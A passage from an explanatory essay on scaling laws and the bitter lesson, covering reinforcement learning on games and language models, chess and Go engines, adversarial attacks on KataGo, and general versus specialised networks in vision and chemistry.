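The explanation for the failure is less convincing than the description of it. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the pattern is less clear in Checkers. The failure still matters for claim B. A larger network trained on enough text reliably reaches a lower loss, whereas in self-play the data and the right answers both change during training, and a larger network can end up worse unless the training method handles those changes.

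### Video games and the cost of experience

Games for one player have no opponent to supply a rating. Hilton and colleagues, working at OpenAI, replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute with which a network of any size in the family can reach that score. If the cheapest way to reach 15 points in StarPilot takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, then 15 points counts as 10¹⁵. On this scale, results in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and an artificial task with handwritten digits all fitted

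I^−β = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the rest are constants. This is nearly the same formula as Kaplan and colleagues used for text, with experience in place of tokens. But the best intrinsic performance rises in proportion to compute by definition. The formula shows how to divide compute between size and experience, and cannot show how many more points a larger budget will buy.

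The best network size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.40 and 0.65 in the video games and about 0.76 in Dota 2. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.50, and Kaplan and colleagues about 0.73. Hilton and colleagues used one training run to represent many budgets, as Kaplan's team had, and warn against trusting the exact figures. They think careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere.

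The tasks differed in how much training they required by more than measurement error could explain. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to be efficient on Dota 2 as on the digits. One likely reason is that when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the learner has trouble working out which action deserves the credit. To test this, the team changed how many earlier choices in the digits task shared the credit for each reward, from 1 to 256. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to this number. If the same is true of real tasks, learning by reward to run a company for a year would take far more training than learning to solve an equation, even with the same exponent.

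Size can't make up for much missing experience either. According to the fitted curve for StarPilot, an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many interactions as the team's largest network to reach that network's final score. To average around 20 points, which a person can do after a few games, the infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions, around 10,000 times as many as the person. For Dota 2, the team roughly estimates 100 to 1,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because people already know how to see, while the networks had to learn from scratch.

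More recent work suggests that better measures can make these curves useful for planning. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. In StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game, they used small runs at Google DeepMind to accurately predict the performance and best settings of runs with up to a hundred times the compute. They then used the predictions to set a new record in Craftax.

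### Learning to reason from checked answers

Reinforcement learning no longer usually starts from an untrained network. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that was pretrained on human text and then learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without human-written examples of reasoning to copy. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers.

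The update scores each attempt relative to the others. Suppose a model gets four of 16 attempts right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. This supports Patel's reply to Sutton, since pretraining on human text makes the first right answers likely enough to find.

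The "Zero" in the model's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but DeepSeek removed much less human knowledge. It removed demonstrations of reasoning only from the second phase of training. People had still written the problems and the pretraining text, which includes a great deal of worked mathematics. For claim A, this shows that a model already trained on a lot of human reasoning doesn't need more examples made specifically to teach it to reason.

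Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of GPU time finding out how far such training can go. Their results on mathematics problems followed an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. With B near 2, as in their best method, ten times C_mid achieves 99% of the possible gain. After that, more compute is almost worthless unless something raises the ceiling.

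For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ceiling was about 61%. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. Several changes raised the ceiling:

- a better formula for the loss
- more problems in each update
- room for longer reasoning, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000
- a larger model
- more exact arithmetic in the network's last layer, which alone took the ceiling from 52% to 61%

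The last of these stopped small rounding differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model. It involved neither size nor any insight into mathematics. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers of different lengths, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed isn't sharp, however. When the team started from the finished method and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, so the good choices partly substitute for one another.

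The evidence on size comes from Scout, a model with 16 expert sub-networks that sends each token through only some of them. Scout reached a much higher performance ceiling than a smaller model, and it passed that model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports claim B, although the two models also differed in design.

The estimated ceilings deserve less confidence than Kaplan's power law did in 2020, because the forecasts have been tested over a much smaller range of compute. The forecasts for text covered a factor of a hundred, while Khatri and colleagues' main forecast covered a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flattening usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits as well as a curve that levels off. Both predicted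 results in mathematics reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The ceilings also apply to a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues' model went through the same 53,000 or so repeatedly, whereas AlphaZero had new games and a better opponent for as long as it trained.

### One hundred billion parameters against a trillion

A more direct test of size in reasoning came in July 2026. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied the DeepSeek-R1-Zero approach to two pretrained models from the same family. One had 104 billion parameters, of which it used 7.4 billion for each token, and the other had a trillion and used 63 billion. With identical training settings, the results on the American AIME mathematics competition were:

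| | 104 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| AIME 2024 | 72% | 89% |
| AIME 2025 | 64% | 83% |

Tang and colleagues describe their results as a confirmation of Sutton's bitter lesson. Their most interesting reason is that the trillion-parameter model set out its reasoning in clear steps and checked its own work without the hand-designed reward that the smaller model had needed. It also tried alternative methods within a single answer. If this holds generally, size can replace hand-built guidance, which would connect claims A and B more closely than anything in the game series does.

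The comparison keeps the laboratory, model family, learning algorithm and settings the same. If anything, the settings should have favoured the smaller model, because the team used it for the tuning experiments. With only two sizes, the comparison can't show a curve or a threshold. The larger model's advantage per training step also doesn't establish an advantage per unit of compute, because each of its steps takes roughly eight times the compute and its pretraining took more as well.

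There is much less evidence about the hand-designed reward than about scores. Tang and colleagues mention the reward in one sentence of their discussion, and the main text doesn't describe it or compare the two models with and without it. They illustrate the larger model's habits with selected examples and don't count how often each occurs. Both models were also still rewarded for putting their thoughts and answer inside the right markers and then stopping, so it is an exaggeration to call human design redundant at a trillion parameters. In tests on the smaller model, loosening this formatting rule led it to add endless garbled text after its answers.

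The larger model probably learned its habits from people. Tang and colleagues trace the swearing to internet forums in the pretraining text, and worked solutions with numbered steps and checks are also common there. So the larger model may already have had the knowledge that the team had to put into the smaller model's reward. If so, the larger model no longer needed a special reward, but the total amount of human knowledge involved did not fall.

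When the team trained the smaller model on solutions from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, it scored 86% on AIME 2024, against about 72% from its own trial and error. A network of that size could evidently hold the skill but had trouble learning it by trial and error. The Oware networks also had enough capacity but failed in training. A poor result at one size in reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the search for good behaviour more than the limits of what the network can represent.

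Tang and colleagues found signs of a limit to discovery in the larger model too. They let it try each problem 1,024 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. This number rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They conclude that reinforcement learning first uncovers abilities left by pretraining and then makes them reliable, but cannot go beyond what pretraining supplied. The measurements support the two phases, but one plateau can't establish an absolute limit, and AlphaZero discovered its skill without any pretraining.

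### What further progress costs

The exponents for text and games measure different things, so it would be wrong to conclude from 0.048 for text and 0.55 for Connect Four that games improve eleven times as fast. The effect of ten times the training compute is easier to compare:

| System | Effect of ten times the compute | Where improvement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Text models up to GPT-3 | Loss about 10% lower | A floor that nobody had measured |
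| Hex | About 500 rating points | Perfect play |
| Connect Four and Pentago | About 220 rating points | Perfect play |
| Reasoning model with 8 billion parameters | From 50% to 99% of the possible gain, starting at the midpoint | About 61% of attempts correct |

Within each game, a given gain in rating always requires the same multiple of compute. A Hex player needs about six times the compute to become a 10-to-1 favourite over its current version, and a Connect Four player needs about 66 times. The reasoning curve rises steeply through the middle and then flattens, so gains are easier at first than in the games and harder later. A laboratory near the ceiling needs a larger pretrained model, longer answers, new problems or a better method to improve further. Some better methods, like the rounding fix, take almost no extra compute to run.

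Reinforcement learning on language models also used little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. At that ratio, reinforcement learning could grow 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, so a single model generation can take up a large part of that 27-fold increase. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes about as much compute as ten new pretraining runs.

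## Later tests in games with stronger engines, harder games and hostile opponents

DeepMind had finished its series by the end of 2019, but others kept building game programs. Most of them wanted to win tournaments or to train a strong program with little computing power, and had no stake in whether its knowledge came from people. Their design choices are therefore a good test of claim A, that people can remove hand-built knowledge from a system without making it perform worse.

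### KataGo

KataGo is a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added four improvements that would suit many games and two that suit only Go. To measure each one, Wu removed it and trained the rest for about two days:

| Addition | What it does | Useful in | Elo points lost without it | Training needed to catch up |
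|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search depths | Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the others, which gives more finished games to learn from | Many games | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced trials | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then deletes the failures from the training target | Many games | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives distant parts of the network a summary of the whole board | Many games | 176 | 1.60 times |
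| Opponent's reply | Trains the network to predict the next reply as well | Many games | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | Go | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go features | Marks ladders, stones close to capture and safe areas in the input, and shortens the end of the game | Go | 161 | 1.55 times |

Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the general additions, 2.6 for the Go-specific ones and 9 for all six. The total saving was larger. KataGo passed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, while ELF had used roughly 50 times as much computation, running 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. The two programs' final networks were the same size. Wu suspects that longer runs would have shown larger effects for several additions, and attributes some of the remaining difference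 to engineering. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it three times. This saves computation early on, but the ablations did not test it.

The ownership target shows how such knowledge helps. AlphaZero's value estimate learns from a single result per game, and a loss doesn't show which part of the board went wrong. KataGo also learns to predict who ends up with each of the 361 points, so if it misjudges a corner, the error shows up in that corner. Wu's general rule is that when a result is made up of parts, the network should be trained to predict the parts. This could apply far beyond Go, but only where someone knows what the parts are.

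Wu's ablations can't show whether knowledge of this kind raises the level a program finally reaches or only gets it there sooner. Claim A is false in Go if the knowledge raises the final level, but holds for anyone with enough computing power if it only saves time. The last column assumes that the weaker versions would catch up. If each doubling of compute adds a fixed number of rating points, as Jones found in Hex, a program that learns 1.55 times as fast stays a fixed number of points ahead for as long as the trend lasts. The two possibilities look the same until the curves flatten, and after two days the programs were only about as strong as human professionals.

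### Stockfish

Chess has a longer record, because Stockfish's volunteers test their changes in tens of thousands of games. In August 2020, less than three years after Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, they added a small neural network alongside the hand-written formula for scoring positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network worked from basic inputs instead of concepts written by experts. A typical move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can recalculate only part of the network, which an ordinary processor can do fast enough. In two tests totaling 100,000 games, the network gained about 90 Elo points over the formula, equivalent to an expected score of 63%. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

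The network learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Those evaluations presumably came from the hand-written formula at the time, so the first networks would have inherited some of its knowledge.

The developers froze the formula but kept it until July 2023. In their note on removing it, reposted as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they call it probably the best of its class. It made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points in 300,000 test games. This is the cleanest evidence for claim A in any game, because the developers took out a large body of expert knowledge and changed nothing else. By then Stockfish used the formula only in positions that one side had nearly won, where speed mattered more than accuracy. In Stockfish 16.1 a second, smaller network took over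 the quick evaluation of easy positions.

Stockfish's search remained specialised. It still uses alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that cannot change the choice of move, together with its old rules of thumb. On the best hardware, it examines more than 500 million positions a second. The developers continue to refine the search by hand, and Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search.

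Stockfish's developers then began designing features again. In 2023 they had given up on the idea that the old formula might suggest new inputs for the network, but within three years they had added "threat inputs", which mark the pieces under attack. In Stockfish 19 they removed redundant threat inputs and added features for pairs of pawns. The release that introduced threat inputs and Stockfish 19 each gained up to about 45 Elo points over the previous release, though the features were only one of several changes.

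Threats follow from where the pieces stand, so the new inputs add no information. They help because the network no longer has to calculate threats and can stay small and fast. A larger network could presumably calculate them, but it would slow the search. In *Stockfish TI is coming*, on a computer chess forum, pohl4711 reported that the extra calculation at first made Stockfish weaker in fast games, and that the gain grew with longer thinking time. If that pattern holds, the features improve the network's evaluation of positions in a way that more search time does not replace. That is some evidence that adding knowledge can raise the level of play at a fixed network size, but it doesn't show how well a much larger network would play without that knowledge.

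### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, has such a network. Its volunteers have entered it for years in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs. Leela won two seasons, in 2019 and early 2020, when Stockfish still relied on the hand-written formula. Stockfish has won all twelve seasons since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Leela as runner-up in six seasons in a row. Stockfish won the last of these finals, in 2025, by 57.5–42.5, a gap of about 50 Elo points. In the season that finished in April 2026, Leela missed the final, and Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer program of the same type as Stockfish, by 59–41.

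Stockfish's network learns from Leela, so this result is not a victory of hand-built knowledge over learning. The team was already using Leela's data for Stockfish 16 in 2023, and for Stockfish 19 it had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. The champion combines a specialised search with an evaluation learned largely from the general method. Stockfish also runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics chips, so no match can give them exactly equal computing power.

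Leela's inputs are still close to AlphaZero's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's current network, a Transformer that receives the pieces on each of the 64 squares in the current position and the previous seven. Leela's software also requires some other information, but this made no noticeable difference to the results.

Monroe and colleagues put their knowledge of chess into the architecture. Many text models treat nearby words as more closely related, but on a chessboard opposite corners can be a single bishop's move apart. The team therefore added a component that calculates, from the whole position, how much attention each square should give every other square. They did not build in the rules for how pieces move. After training, one part of the network followed many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly the king's moves late in it.

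In networks of about 4 million parameters, the component added 83 Elo points compared with a standard way of encoding position. A network with the component could match one without it at about 60% of the size. In the full engine, the new Transformer with 191 million parameters beat an older convolutional network with 195 million by more than 100 points at each of three time limits. Size therefore explains none of the gain, but some of it may come from replacing convolution with attention, a step towards a more general design. With Transformers of this kind, Leela won one TCEC cup and two shorter TCEC tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

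The Leela Chess Zero project sometimes expresses these gains as savings in size. Its *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that a richer first layer made a network play as if it were 15% larger, while adding only 5% to its running time. Knowledge with this effect reduces the computation needed for a given strength of play, and someone with more hardware could get the same improvement from a larger network.

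### Chess without search

All these engines look ahead before they move. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in each position, and trained Transformers to predict the resulting evaluations, roughly 15 billion in total. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

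The network did not search, but it was trained on evaluations from Stockfish 16, which searched for up to 50 milliseconds for each one and still contained remnants of the hand-written formula. The training data therefore included the results of search and human knowledge, much as GPT-3's training text included grammar that nobody had programmed into the model. The result shows that a network can store much of what search discovers, but it is weak evidence that a system could have become this good without any search.

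Monroe and colleagues later compared Ruoss's networks with Leela's, also without search:

| Network | Parameters | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Computation per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss, small | 9 million | 2,044 | 86.2% | 14 billion operations |
| Ruoss, medium | 136 million | 2,257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| Ruoss, large | 270 million | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
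| Leela, Transformer | 191 million | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |

Ruoss's networks improved with size, as claim B predicts. Leela's Transformer had a higher rating than any of them while using less than a fiftieth of the largest one's computation. Most of the saving comes from picking a move in one pass, whereas Ruoss's networks evaluate every legal move separately. The networks also had different teachers, so the higher rating can't be attributed entirely to chess-shaped attention. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a newer attempt at searchless chess, fine-tunes the released version of Leela's network.

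### StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

AlphaZero could not play StarCraft II, a real-time war game with hidden information and, by DeepMind's count, about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaStar to play it and published the results in 2019.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. During reinforcement learning, the team still used the human games, penalising AlphaStar for straying too far from human play and rewarding it for following opening plans taken from the recordings. They found this use of human data critical. An untrained program that acts at random in StarCraft will almost never stumble on a winning plan, which is the same difficulty that Patel raised about language models.

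Another weakness of self-play was that a program practising only against its latest version could cycle through strategies without getting better. For example, an early attack beats a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and investment beats the defence. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs, including some whose only purpose was to find flaws in the main ones.

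OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, used no recorded games, but people supplied knowledge in other ways. OpenAI's engineers wrote a reward that gave credit for gold, kills and damage to enemy buildings as well as for winning. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy. The program received about 16,000 values describing the game instead of the screen image, and it played with only 17 of the more than 100 characters.

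In an earlier experiment with a one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses. The program learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of a semi-professional, below OpenAI's best. The run was also smaller, so we can't tell whether a program trained this way would eventually have caught up. Training for the full game took ten months, so a tenfold slowdown there would have been impractical.

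Diplomacy is harder for a different reason. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so nobody can win for long without allies. Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022 and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. It had learned to negotiate from the messages in about 40,000 human games. It also chose its moves by a rule that kept them close to what people do:

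π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is the action's expected value, and λ sets how much weight the program gives to human play. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move's expected value is 1 point higher. The program plays the better move 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 76% of the time with λ = 0.3.

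Meta's researchers had first tried pure self-play in a version of Diplomacy without messages. It produced superhuman play when they cut the game down to two players. In the full game, six self-taught programs did well against one that imitated people, but a single self-taught program did badly among six imitators. Self-play worked with two players because, when one's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average against anyone, and good self-play moves towards it. With seven players and alliances there is no such guarantee, and the best move depends on what the others expect. More computing power would have made the program better at playing with copies of itself.

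Self-play can succeed even in games with hidden information. DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game in which the opponent's pieces are concealed, without any human games, and in 2022 it won 84% of its matches against expert players online. Its developers had to invent a learning rule that settles on the unbeatable strategy instead of circling around it. Claim A therefore extends well beyond chess and Go, as long as two players have opposite interests and somebody finds the right algorithm. In StarCraft and Dota 2, human knowledge replaced exploration that would have required an enormous amount of computation. In Diplomacy, the program needed human knowledge to understand the people it dealt with, which it could not have learned through self-play.

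### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

All the results so far are averages over games against opponents who try to play well. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which they chose because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. When looking ahead, it could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

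Their first attack won by luring KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules that computers use, and many Go players objected that KataGo had really won. The second attack, called cyclic, is much harder to dismiss. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it can no longer save it, and loses a huge number of stones.

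The cyclic attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When the team let KataGo examine 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72% of the games. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

The attacker plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it, even though a 97% score against KataGo would normally mean it was far stronger than KataGo. KataGo in turn beats the amateurs, and no set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. A rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has met, and puts no limit on how badly it may do against a new one. DeepMind's evidence for claim A consists of ratings and match scores, so it supports the claim for average strength but provides little evidence of reliability.

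The weakness probably did not come simply from leaving out human knowledge. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, cyclic attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and three other superhuman programs. ELF and Leela Zero, which follow AlphaZero closely, have no inputs that mark stones close to capture, but KataGo has such inputs and still lost. Further training had not removed the weakness either. The KataGo networks that Wang and colleagues attacked had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as many as Wu's original run. A more likely cause is that good players seldom build large rings, so self-play would have produced few examples. Neumann and Gros found that networks trained by self-play judge common positions best. People who understand why stones are safe can apply the idea to a ring the first time they see one.

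Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, tested three defences in 2024:

- KataGo's developers had added positions with cyclic groups to its training. The old attack mostly stopped working, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in alternation for several rounds. A fresh attacker beat the final version 81% of the time.
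- They replaced the convolutional network with a vision Transformer, in case convolution was to blame for missing a pattern that spans the board. The new program was just short of superhuman. It was vulnerable even to the original attack, and an attacker trained against it won 78%.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had learned the examples but not the general principle, even though the researchers knew exactly which attack they were defending against and could generate as many examples of it as they liked.

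A mixed design has since done somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* alternates convolutional layers with Transformer layers, which raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9% and improved the network's handling of both rings and ladders. The attack's success rate fell from about 70% to 24%, but that attacker had trained against other programs. Each of Tseng's defences looked much weaker once a new attacker had trained against the defended program itself.

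## General and specialised systems compared in vision, science, mathematics and robotics

Games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, so success there is weak evidence for claim C, that general networks and more computing power will be enough in most fields. A test of the claim must compare general and specialised networks in fields where data are harder to get. It must also cover several sizes, to show whether the specialised network's lead shrinks, lasts or grows as size increases.

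### Head starts and lasting advantages

Suppose that each network's loss follows a power law, L = a × C^(−γ), where C is training compute, γ is the exponent and the constant a sets the height of the curve. The losses in this illustration come from invented formulas:

| Network | C = 1 | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: C^−0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Specialised, lower constant: 0.5 × C^−0.2 | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.032 |
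| Specialised, higher exponent: C^−0.3 | 1.00 | 0.126 | 0.016 |
| Specialised, lower constant and lower exponent: 0.5 × C^−0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.126 |

The general network always needs 32 times the compute to match the second row, which will eventually be affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper, so a lower constant is only a head start. A higher exponent gives a lasting advantage, because the compute the general network needs to match the third row rises from about 32 times as much in the middle column to 1,000 times in the last. In the fourth row, the general network catches up and then wins, as we would expect from Sutton's essay. The second and third rows have the same loss at C = 1,000, so a comparison at that size alone could not distinguish a head start from a lasting advantage.

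Researchers disagree about whether design can change the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for current language models it mostly can't, because the exponents come from mechanisms that all these models share, such as the averaging of many layers, and architectural details affect only the constants. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports small exceptions. Doubling the number of passes through a network's core layers partway through training gave an advantage that grew with scale, from a factor of 1.09 to 1.16, while making the network deeper relative to its width improved only the constant. Neither paper considers domain-specific knowledge, which could have larger effects.

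### Vision

Convolution fitted awkwardly with the argument of Sutton's essay, because it was built-in knowledge that modern vision systems had kept. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which leaves out most of this knowledge. It cuts a picture into small squares and processes them as a language model processes words. It has to learn from data that a cat on the left of a picture looks like a cat on the right.

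After pretraining on about 300 million images, the vision transformers matched the performance of ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, with a half to a quarter of the compute. Hybrids that began with convolutional layers did slightly better than pure transformers when compute was limited, but this lead vanished in the larger models. The results seemed to show clearly that a general design had overtaken one with built-in knowledge of images.

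ResNets were five years old by then, however, and convolution was only one of the ways in which they differed from transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network that performed as well as similarly sized Swin Transformers, or better, after large-scale pretraining. (Swin is a transformer design that itself puts back some of the built-in locality.) Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images and compared them with published results for transformers. The scores are for ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects:

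| Network | Type | Pretraining, in core-hours on the same chip | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison is inexact because the transformers had learned from a slightly smaller collection of images, Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times, and the NFNets were designed for this particular chip. But pretraining had a much larger effect than the choice between the two designs. The best NFNet without extra data reached 86.8%, while the pretrained one reached 90.4% with a further adjustment to fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues conclude that, among sensibly designed networks, compute and data matter most.

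This supports Sutton's claim about compute but not his claim that built-in knowledge does harm. Convolution gave the networks no lasting advantage, but it didn't hold them back either, even with four billion images. The earlier gap between ResNets and transformers must have come largely from other parts of the design and training.

### Molecules

Symmetry matters more in chemistry, where an error can make a simulated molecule behave in physically impossible ways. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The standard quantum-mechanical method needs about a thousand times as much computation when the number of electrons grows tenfold. A neural network can learn to approximate its results using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

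Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Researchers call a network equivariant if its design guarantees this, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. Other networks have to learn the symmetry from examples. If scaling exponents depend on the number of features in the data, building in the symmetry should raise the exponent.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested this on 34 million molecular structures. They trained four kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each compute budget:

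| Network | Built-in symmetry | Exponent for compute | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None for rotation | 0.142 | Loss 28% lower |
| EGNN | Tracks simple directions | 0.173 | 33% lower |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% lower |
| eSEN | Tracks more complex geometric patterns | 0.403 | 60% lower |

The ratio of the plain network's loss to eSEN's grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute. A small test could mislead, because in the fitted curves GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN below about 12 petaFLOP (1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations) and a higher loss above it.

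Several checks support the result. The symmetric networks use graphics chips less efficiently, but the networks' ranking stayed the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Within eSEN, letting the network track finer geometric patterns raised the exponent further, so the trend does not depend only on comparing unrelated designs. Training the plain network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry left its exponent unchanged and took about six times as much compute.

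The effect is surprisingly large. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three of them. If the exponent varied inversely with the number of coordinates, it should rise by about 3%, but eSEN's is nearly three times the plain network's. Something besides symmetry in the narrow sense is probably involved. The four networks also differ in how many atoms they process together, and the plain one got worse as it grew deeper. The comparison omitted the best general candidate, the ordinary transformer, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found it unstable in training.

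Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, had run a better-matched comparison on a different problem. They trained two transformers, one ordinary and one equivariant, to predict how solid objects move and collide. Over budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary one's. Both losses fell with compute at similar rates, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error. If both exponents are 0.25, the ordinary network needs about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Extrapolated, the two fitted curves would cross near 10²⁷ FLOP, but the uncertainty is so large that they may never cross.

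Equivariant networks lose some of their head start in practice because they run less efficiently on existing hardware. The equivariant network's lead grew when data was scarce, but Brehmer and colleagues could remove this extra advantage by training the ordinary transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each scene. These copies take only a few lines of code to produce and had much the same effect as a specialised architecture, though they still put human knowledge into the training data.

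A stronger general design has since appeared in chemistry too. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the architecture of the language model LLaMA 2 on raw atomic coordinates. With a billion parameters, it was competitive in accuracy with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained with the same data and compute, and it ran faster. It learned to rotate its predicted forces almost exactly with the molecule and to pay less attention to distant atoms, at rates resembling the laws of electrostatics. The comparison used only one compute budget, so it can't show which model's scaling curve is steeper, but it does show that the plain network's poor exponent need not apply to every general design.

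Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate which symmetries a network can realistically learn from transformed copies of its examples:

| Symmetry | Copies needed per structure |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifting the structure within a repeating cell | About 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

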